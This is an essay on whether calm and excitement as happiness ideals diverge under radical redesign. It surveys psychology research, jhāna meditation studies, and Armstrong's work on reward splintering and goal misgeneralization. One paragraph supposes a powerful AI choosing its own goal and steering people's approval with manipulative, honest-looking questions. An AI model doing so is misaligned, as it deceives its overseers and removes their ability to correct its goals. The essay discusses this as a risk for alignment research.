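Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, got a similar result with a different question. They used answers from 7,167 people in 41 countries, published by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues in 2000, and newer answers from 12,819 people in 49 countries. Both surveys asked how an ideal person would respond to statements about life satisfaction. In the newer survey, only about 15 percent of participants gave the highest possible ideal. About a quarter did not want to be happier, though they were below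 the top of the scale.

Ideals were higher in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Krys and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between how WEIRD a country was and how high its people set the ideal, after controlling for people's actual satisfaction. Psychologists who assume that everyone wants to be as happy as possible may therefore be generalising from the societies they know best.

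Neither team asked how calm or excited people would like to be. Satisfaction with life is also a judgement rather than a feeling, and an ideal person might be slightly dissatisfied because she is still trying to improve. Krys and colleagues say that trying to improve is an important value in Japan. These surveys are good evidence that most people don't say they want the maximum, but they can't show how much calm or excitement would be enough.

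### Is moderation part of the ideal?

Someone who chooses 75 out of 100 may think 75 is the best amount of happiness, or may expect anything higher to cause trouble. A designer would need to know which, because in the second case the designer could prevent the trouble and offer 100.

Hornsey and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked people how long they would like to live if they aged normally, and then how long if a pill kept them young. In the first study, the median answer rose from 90 years to 120, so people had limited their first answer partly because of how they expected to age. But only 29 percent wanted to live forever. The others may have thought that a century or two was enough, or expected problems that the pill would not solve, such as outliving their friends.

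The answers about eternal youth were also unstable. In Peru the median answer was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second. Many people probably had no settled view about such a long life, and the same may be true of a life without sadness.

Hornsey and colleagues did not ask a matching pair of questions about happiness, but they suggest three reasons why people in the more moderate cultures might stop short of maximum happiness. One is that people who expect feelings to keep changing may think great happiness will soon give way to unhappiness. That prediction would be false if a designer could hold a feeling steady. Another is that people who see their lives as bound up with others' may think it immature to put their own happiness first. This objection is about priorities, so it would remain however well the redesign worked.

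The remaining reason, that good experiences may require bad ones, could be a prediction or part of the ideal itself. If sadness only helps people enjoy what comes later, a designer might find a substitute for it. But some people may think a perfect life includes grief for a friend who dies. Medical Xpress (2018) quotes Hornsey as saying that people's notions of perfection "embrace both light and dark", which fits the second reading better.

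Krys and colleagues also describe research on people who are wary of happiness. Some believe that being happy makes bad things more likely or makes people worse. Others believe that happiness, or the pursuit of it, harms the person or those around her. These beliefs are all about consequences, so a designer who could prevent those consequences could answer them.

Another reason to doubt a forecast is that Krys and colleagues trace the wish for maximum happiness to places where life was comparatively safe, with a mild climate and little disease. If they are right, people want more happiness as life gets safer, and a designer who removed every danger might find few people who still wanted a moderate amount. However, their evidence consists of correlations between countries. South Korea, Hong Kong and Japan are rich, yet they had the three lowest averages in the second study by Hornsey and colleagues,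 so comfort alone does not seem to make people want the maximum.

Some of the restraint may come from people avoiding the end of the scale. Most participants in the first study did not ask for complete health, even though it is hard to think of any trouble it would cause. Hornsey and colleagues reply that cultures also differed when people wrote in their own numbers for lifespan and intelligence, and that Indonesians and Filipinos gave high answers on the scale while other Asians gave low ones. This is good evidence that cultures differ, but it doesn't show that people who answered 75 would have refused 100.

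People's stated preference for moderation therefore probably reflects a mixture of forecast, ideal and habit. The ideal matters most here because it would give a designer a level to aim for instead of a direction to keep pushing in, so extra power would not keep driving the two ideals apart.

A target can still go wrong if a powerful designer pursues it. Someone who chooses 75 for happiness presumably wants to be sad when something sad happens. A designer could reach 75 by giving her a fixed dose of sadness on random afternoons, but that sadness wouldn't be a response to anything. The designer could also spend unlimited resources on keeping the level from slipping, much as an Epicurean who has all the pleasure she can use might still want more safety. And a moderate level for each person doesn't settle how many people there should be.

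### Thrilled and still

A person might also meet both ideals at once. *Self-Reported Trait Mindfulness and Affective Reactivity* quotes a 2015 definition by Desbordes and colleagues, who describe equanimity as an even-minded state or lasting tendency towards all experiences, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. By this definition, a skydiver could be equanimous in mid-air if she enjoyed the fall without clinging to it and did not mind when it ended. But Desbordes and colleagues expected equanimity to change bodily reactions such as sweating and heart rate, so in practice it may still tend to calm people down.

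Other uses of the word are harder to combine with excitement. Juneau and colleagues point out that Buddhist texts also use it for a neutral feeling, neither painful nor pleasant; nobody can feel both thrilled and neutral about the same thing.

*The Effects of Dose, Practice Habits, and Objects of Focus*, a study of people who meditated with an app, measured equanimity by how little a user's mood varied over five sessions. A permanently elated person would be perfectly equanimous on this measure, and so would a permanently miserable one. Under Desbordes and colleagues' definition, we would also need to know how the elated person would react if the elation ended.

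The best evidence that great pleasure and stillness can go together comes from jhāna, the meditative absorption that Sāriputta described. In *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, Brahinsky, Mago and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who had practised it on a ten-day retreat in the US state of Georgia. Their teacher had told one student to stop smiling in case she strained a muscle. Such meditators look completely calm from the outside, but one said it felt as if the body had become a power plant, and another described "an exuberant happiness" that was not calm at all.

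But the thrill and the stillness may have come one after the other. Brahinsky and colleagues could not always tell whether people were describing the time before, during or after absorption. The retreat's teacher, who co-wrote the paper, says that people in deep absorption notice little except the object of their attention, often an inner light. On her account, they would mostly notice changes in their joy while entering absorption or after leaving it.

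Laboratory studies support parts of what meditators report. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* presents evidence that a meditator can stimulate the brain's reward system without the electrical current that the rats and patients needed, and that activity falls at the same time in areas that handle sight, hearing and speech. But a case study can't show how many people could learn to do this.

*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) studied ten people who had meditated for an average of 8,820 hours. On each of four days, they practised both jhāna and ordinary mindfulness of breathing. During jhāna, their senses faded more and they breathed more slowly. Slow breathing suggests the body was calm, although an average over a whole session could hide a short burst of excitement near the start.

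Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 experienced meditators as they moved through eight stages of jhāna. Activity in the locus coeruleus, a part of the brainstem that helps control arousal, fell as the stages progressed. This fits Sāriputta's account, in which rapture fades along the way.

But participants in Yang and colleagues' study rated bliss and joy only for the first two stages, contentment only for the third and equanimity only for the fourth. The ratings therefore can't show whether anyone felt both bliss and equanimity in the same stage, which is what we most want to know. Participants also had to lie in a noisy scanner and press a button at each change of stage, which may have disturbed the deeper states.

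*Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation* (2026) includes ratings of how intense each stage was. A high rating would not indicate the level of arousal, because peace can be intense too.

If meditators describe these states accurately, intense pleasure does not require speed, risk or any other outside event, and people who give up craving need not settle for mild contentment. Someone who wants the highest peak and someone who wants to be free of craving might therefore recommend the same meditation. But one of the people Brahinsky and colleagues interviewed compared jhāna to an adrenaline rush and said that people spend the rest of the day trying, and failing, to repeat it. The bliss may be free of craving while it lasts but leave people with plenty of craving afterwards.

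Jhāna does not remove the conflict over arousal. A mind may feel energised while its body is still, but it can't be highly activated and quiet in the same respect at the same time. Practitioners also prefer quiet, as Sāriputta did, and warn each other not to get attached to the joy. A designer who wanted pleasant arousal would keep the mind in the early jhānas, while one who wanted quiet would move it to the later ones.

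Equanimity could also weaken excitement that depends on caring about a result. A football fan who would be as much at peace with a defeat as with a win may find the last five minutes of a close match less thrilling than the fan next to her does. She could still enjoy the noise and the speed, so this is a problem only for people who think excitement requires something to be at stake.

### Taking turns

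Many people who like both calm and excitement would rather alternate between them than feel both at once. Rest is more welcome after excitement and prepares people for more of it, and too much of either gets tedious.

Brahinsky and colleagues found a version of this in two religious practices that look like opposites, jhāna and speaking in tongues. When speaking in tongues, charismatic Christians give up control of their speech to God and utter sounds with no ordinary meaning. They may cry, laugh or shake, but they often describe feeling serene at the height of worship. People who practise jhāna often feel intense joy before they reach stillness.

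Brahinsky and colleagues propose that focused attention, arousal and letting go strengthen one another in both practices. Their hypothesis is based on interviews, but if it is right, people may find some kinds of deep calm hard to reach without excitement, and vice versa.

An invented example shows how tiredness and boredom can keep the two ideals close. Suppose that someone who loves excitement gets 10 points from an exciting hour, minus *d* points for each exciting hour immediately before it. A quiet hour gives her no points but restores her completely. If she keeps repeating *n* exciting hours followed by one quiet hour, then:

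average points per hour = (10*n* − *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (*n* + 1)

The same formula applies, with the roles reversed, to someone who loves calm, because quiet hours bore her and one lively hour restores her. The table gives the schedule with the highest average for each person.

| Points lost for each earlier hour (*d*) | Best stretch of the favourite feeling | Excited share of the excitement lover's time | Excited share of the calm lover's time |
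|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 hours | 67–75% | 25–33% |
| 0.5 | 5 or 6 hours | 83–86% | 14–17% |
| 0.1 | 13 hours | 93% | 7% |
| 0 | Without end | 100% | 0% |

In the top row, each woman spends at least a quarter of her time on the other's favourite feeling, though she values it only as a break. As a designer reduces tiredness and boredom, each woman needs fewer breaks and the two lives move apart, until in the bottom row neither needs any. This happens without either woman changing her values or deciding to become an extremist.

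The argument from recovery therefore fails if the mind can be thoroughly redesigned. The argument from contrast also fails if contrast matters only because people get used to whatever they feel, since a designer could remove that tendency too.

Alternation can survive if people value the sequence for its own sake. A climber resting at the top of a mountain enjoys more than the absence of effort, because she is resting after that climb. A designer could give her the same pleasant quiet in an armchair, but without the climb it would not be the rest she wanted.

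Someone who thinks like the climber has a broader ideal, in which calm and excitement both have a place even when neither is needed to make the other possible. A designer following her ideal would keep both feelings but would have little guidance on when to switch between them. In ordinary life, people's bodies and the calendar mostly determine the timing. Oishi's father, for example, has a crop to bring in, a festival and a trip to the hot springs. Without tiredness or seasons, a mind could switch between serenity and elation every second or every thousand years, and either schedule would fit the ideal of "both in turn".

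### When the split is real, avoidable or only verbal

If calm means equanimity or freedom from craving, and excitement means intense pleasure, both sides could be content with a blissful mind that clings to nothing. They would disagree only about whether to call it calm or thrilled. The jhāna reports make such a mind more plausible, but they don't yet show that anyone has stayed in that state for long.

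The split is avoidable when people want a certain amount of calm or excitement, or want both for their own sake. It then appears only if someone ignores part of what they want, as the designer did with the woman who loved quiet evenings. How often people have such wants depends on how much of the moderation they report would remain if they no longer feared the side effects, which the surveys by Hornsey and Krys can't show.

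The two ideals conflict only when people decide to maximise them. Suppose one person always wants more quiet pleasure and another always wants more pleasant arousal. Once they have got rid of the troubles they both dislike, any further step towards one ideal is a step away from the other. People who want only moderate amounts of each feeling differ mainly in taste.

A strict tranquilist and someone who adds up excitement disagree even about creating a single child, so their conflict over creating new minds does not depend on the decision to maximise.

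## How should "happiness" be extended to cases no one has lived through?

Anyone who promotes happiness for other people has to serve both those who want calm and those who want excitement. A health ministry can mostly avoid choosing between them because it still has plenty of illness and loneliness to reduce. A powerful AI system instructed to promote happiness could run out of such work, and would then have to decide what the instruction meant. Armstrong has several proposals for making that decision, and most of them would also suit a ministry or a single person.

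### Noticing the split and slowing down

The system first has to detect that "happiness" has splintered. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a measure for this. The system lists rules that would explain everything people have told it about happiness so far. Each rule *r* gets a weight *f*(*r*), which is larger if the rule is simple and fits the examples closely. Let *m*(*r*) be the highest score the system could expect by pursuing *r*. Then:

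splintering = Σ *f*(*r*) × *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) × *r*)

The left-hand term adds up what the system could achieve by following each rule alone. The right-hand term is the best it can do by following a single compromise between the rules.

Suppose two rules, calm and excitement, each have a weight of ½. A cottage scores 10 for calm and 6 for excitement, a trek scores 6 and 10, and a seaside town scores 9 and 9. The best option under either rule alone scores 10, and the best compromise, the town, averages 9, so the gap is 1. Now suppose the options are permanent serenity, which scores 100 for calm and −50 for excitement, and permanent elation, which scores the reverse. The best option under either rule alone scores 100, but both options average 25, so the gap is 75.

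Armstrong wants the system to become more cautious as this gap widens. One way is to give the most weight to whichever rule gives an option its lowest score. Other designs for cautious AI systems fix the level of caution in advance, and Armstrong thinks they offer little guidance on how high to set it. People already have a rough version of his signal, since they often feel torn when two things they value no longer go together.

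The system's definition of happiness needs care because the system acts on it. Armstrong's example is anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people cannot form new memories. If we decide that people with this condition are not truly happy, a system that promotes happiness may freely sacrifice how they feel to other goals. A permanently serene person would face the same risk if the definition required excitement.

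### What asking can settle

The system could also ask people what they meant. Armstrong suggests questions that distinguish between rules that fit the known examples well but are hard to satisfy together. A question about toothache would not help, but one about permanent serenity might.

Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, and whether asking people works depends on which kind it is. Sometimes people have a preference but have not stated it in enough detail. The woman who asked for calm and meant an hour with a book could have cleared up the designer's mistake in one sentence. At other times people have no settled preference to report. His example is a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia held together, such a man could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once. An interviewer in 1985 could have asked which he would choose if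 they conflicted, but his answer might have been a guess about himself.

Many views about extreme happiness are probably guesses of this kind, since people's answers about eternal youth and the experience machine varied widely between studies and between versions of the question. One rough test is to ask the same question in several ways. If the answers agree, people probably already had a preference. If the answers change with the wording, asking more questions will mostly produce more conflicting answers.

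A system that can predict which question will lead people to endorse serenity and which will lead them to endorse elation can choose its own goal and get people to approve it. Armstrong would train the system on examples of manipulative and honest questions so that it prefers the honest ones. But he expects a powerful enough system to find honest-looking questions that lead to either answer. At that point people could teach it nothing more, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

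That is a lot to leave to a system, especially as Armstrong does not think there is always a right answer. He suggests that people extend their values by appealing to broader principles, such as consistency and respect for the individual. Where these principles support different answers, he would accept a conservative mix of those answers and stop expecting to learn which is correct.

### Staying away from strange worlds

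A simpler response is to avoid situations where the answer is unclear. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong discusses a species created to be willing slaves. Once the species exists, freeing its members against their will seems pointless, and changing what they want seems wrong. He concludes that it would be better not to create them, and proposes an automatic penalty for situations in which a strong preference loses its usual associations.

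*Models of preferences in distant situations* considers computer copies of human minds that resemble the originals but have lost some detail. These copies might have lost everything that makes a human life go well, so it may be best to avoid making them rather than work out what our preferences imply about them. A designer could treat permanent elation the same way.

Armstrong admits that the penalty builds in a bias towards the status quo, but he intends it only as a starting point that other preferences can outweigh after reflection. His example is sexuality, where older assumptions have broken down and many people are content with the result. One reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* goes further, proposing to steer the world away from extreme choices altogether while slowly widening the range of situations that ordinary morality can handle. This would suit most of the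 people Hornsey and colleagues surveyed, who did not ask for the maximum, but it would be less useful to someone whose rivals are already building strange minds.

### Tests on AI systems

Researchers have tested parts of these proposals on concepts much simpler than happiness. Armstrong calls extending a concept from known examples to unfamiliar ones "concept extrapolation". In practice, a system produces several interpretations of the examples, and then the system or a person chooses among them.

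The failure it is meant to prevent is easy to produce. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Agents that had trained with the coin in more varied places did this less often.

A year later Aligned AI, a company Armstrong helped start, released a test that involves happiness. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a set of labelled pictures in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The system also sees unlabelled pictures, and in some of these the word doesn't match the expression. It has to learn to sort by expression and, separately, by text, so that a person can say which was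 intended. When 10 percent of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, the company's method scored 0.925, while mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies a related method to the same game. Without any reward, the system explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate goals: reach the coin, or reach the right-hand end.

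| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right whatever happens | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked out | 71.70% |

One answer from a person clearly helped, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's claim to have solved the problem is somewhat overstated. The averaging agent did fairly well because it could often pick up the coin on its way to the right, whereas a mind can't be both permanently serene and permanently elated.

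Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in more detail in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They train two classifiers on the same labelled examples, then run both on unlabelled ones to find the cases where they disagree most. Further training makes each classifier more confident in its own answer to those cases, and the cycle repeats. Small accidental differences can then grow into two distinct concepts, such as one for faces and one for words.

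The researchers have to guess a minimum for how often the two concepts conflict in the new data. Across six data sets of images and text, a guess of 10 percent worked best when the true rate was 10 percent, and less well as conflicts became more common. A guess of 50 percent worked well when the true rate was 50 percent or higher, and poorly when it was lower. For happiness, the larger obstacle is finding new data in which the concepts conflict. There are plenty of quiet and noisy holidays to use as examples, but no examples of permanently elated minds.

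These experiments also assume that somebody knows the right answer. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) calculates how many labelled examples are enough to pick the best of *N* readings with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*:

labels = 2(log 2*N* − log *δ*) / Δ²

Δ is the difference between the error rates of the two best readings. With two readings and a 95 percent chance of success, about 35 labels are enough if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and about 880 if they differ by 10. No number is enough if the people supplying the labels have not decided what they think.

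More recent methods make similar assumptions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) requires a reliable signal of the true goal in situations where two goals require different actions, and leaves cases without such a signal to future work. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) needs no labels, because it treats a feature as irrelevant if the model before fine-tuning would assign a low probability to the feature's link with the task. That may work for an odd tone of voice that happens to appear in some training texts, but calm and excitement are both part of the concept of happiness.

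Researchers also can't yet say reliably how a trained system will extend its goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and notes that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behavior in such environments. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that good average results over mixed test cases can hide failures on a coherent group of them. So a system could agree with people about the happiness of nearly every life and still be wrong about all the very calm ones.

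If people disagree about a case, it may be better not to train a system on a single answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that differences between the people who label data are often real rather than noise, and that training on the majority vote makes a system overconfident. In the Gallup poll, most people preferred a calm life, so a system trained on the majority answer would learn that a happy life is calm. A system trained on the whole distribution of answers would represent the disagreement, but it would still need a rule for deciding what to do about it.

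### Four worlds

Suppose a designer can choose among four worlds whose people are split evenly between calm and excitement as their ideal of happiness. Each score in the next table is the average over everyone in that world, and 0 is the level of ordinary life today.

| World | Calm score | Excitement score | Average of the two | Lower of the two | Worst score that any person gets by either ideal |
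|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone serene | 100 | −50 | 25 | −50 | −50 |
| Everyone elated | −50 | 100 | 25 | −50 | −50 |
| Half in each state | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| Modest improvement for all | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A designer who maximises the average has no reason to choose between the first three worlds. If she maximises the lower score instead, she picks the world with half the people in each state, because it doesn't score badly overall by either ideal. But every individual in that world scores −50 by one of the ideals. If she wants to protect the worst-placed person by both ideals, she has to settle for modest improvement.

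She could also judge each person only by their own ideal. Everyone who loves calm could choose serenity and everyone who loves excitement could choose elation, and each would score 100. If she assigned the two states at random, half the people would get the wrong one and the average would be 25. If she got every assignment wrong, the average would be −50. Yet all three arrangements have the same calm and excitement scores, 25 and 25, so a designer who looked only at those scores could not tell the best from the worst.

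Letting people sort themselves also works when the ideals are unevenly spread. If 80 percent of people love calm, making everyone serene gives an average score of 70, judged by people's own ideals, while sorting still gives 100. Sorting works less well for someone like Alexander, whose own moral intuitions conflict. It gives no guidance about new minds, because their designer chooses their ideal and can make any state match it perfectly.

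### Putting two ideals on one scale

In the table, 100 points of calm count as much as 100 points of excitement, but nothing about calm or excitement requires this. Someone who loves excitement could say that the excitement scores should be doubled, or that ordinary life is so dull that it should score −100 rather than 0. The table below shows how these changes affect each rule. It also adds a rule based on minimax regret. For each world, this rule measures how far the score on each ideal falls below the highest score any of the four worlds gets on that ideal. It then picks the world whose larger shortfall is smallest.

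| Rule | Original scores | Excitement scores doubled | Excitement scores lowered by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Three-way tie | Everyone elated | Three-way tie |
| Highest lower score | Half in each state | Half in each state | Everyone elated |
| Smallest large shortfall | Half in each state | Tie between half in each state and everyone elated | Half in each state |
| Best for the worst-placed person | Modest improvement | Modest improvement | Everyone elated |
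| Each person by their own ideal | People sort themselves | People sort themselves | People sort themselves |

Armstrong's measure of splintering has the same weakness, since it also adds scores from different rules.

A reader of Alexander's post suggests choosing units so that rival standards roughly agree about ordinary cases, and then maximising the lowest score. As long as ordinary life remains an option, this should never lead to a world that either standard rates as worse than ordinary life. But agreement about ordinary cases can't settle how to score more extreme ones. A calm score based on Epicurus's limit to pleasure might stop at 20, while an excitement score based on the highest peak could climb to 1,000. A designer who averaged the two would nearly always favour excitement, only because its scale goes further.

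She could prevent this by giving each ideal's best available world a score of 100, but then the result would depend on which worlds are available. Suppose she discovers a new form of elation that scores −50 for calm and 1,000 for excitement on the original scale. To bring its excitement score down to 100, she has to divide all the excitement scores by ten. Universal serenity now averages 47.5 (100 for calm and −5 for excitement) and the new elation averages 25, so discovering a far more exciting world has given her a reason to make everyone serene.

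If people can choose between calm and excitement, the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, as long as everyone can have the state they prefer. If elation takes ten times the resources that serenity does, and there isn't enough for everybody, she has to decide again. She might give people equal resources instead of trying to give them equal happiness. This would leave people who prefer elation worse off by their own standard, but they could check that they had received their share.

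### What caution costs, and whose ideals it protects

In the four worlds, the most cautious choice gives everyone a 12, although each person could have had 100 if people had sorted themselves. One reader of *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* argues that caution is still sensible. A powerful optimiser brings about whichever situation it rates highest. If it badly overrates one strange world out of many, people will end up living there, but if it underrates a good one, they only miss an opportunity.

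The missed opportunity could be very large, though, if it lasted for thousands of years. The argument therefore justifies delay better than refusal, since people can later enter a world they at first avoided, but may be unable to leave a bad one. The status quo is also not neutral between all the views, because a strict tranquilist, who counts every new child as a loss, would not see ordinary life as a safe default.

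Another objection is that caution protects ideals which people hold largely because of where they grew up. A different reader of the same post reverses the choice by imagining a world whose people are happier than we are because their desires fit together, but who cannot conceive of liberty. Should we change them so that they miss it? If not, it is hard to explain why we should refuse to become like them, except that we started here. The reader finds such cases ambiguous and accepts some bias towards the status quo, though with doubts.

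Armstrong replies that he is trying to capture a particular person's values at a particular time, and from that person's perspective, losing those values is a loss. This is consistent, but it would equally protect any ideal a person was taught. A third reader brings up a man whom a wizard has brainwashed into wanting to be a slave. Most people would change him back, and Armstrong agrees that there is a reason to, because the man had earlier wishes about his own future. But a child who grows up learning to love calm has no earlier ideal to restore.

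A designer could at least make the choice reversible. She could let people choose serenity or elation for a year, return them to ordinary feeling, and then ask whether they want to go back to the state they chose. Their answers would be better informed than any they could give now. But a year of perfect serenity might also change how much calm they wanted, as a much shorter meditation course did in the experiment Tsai describes.
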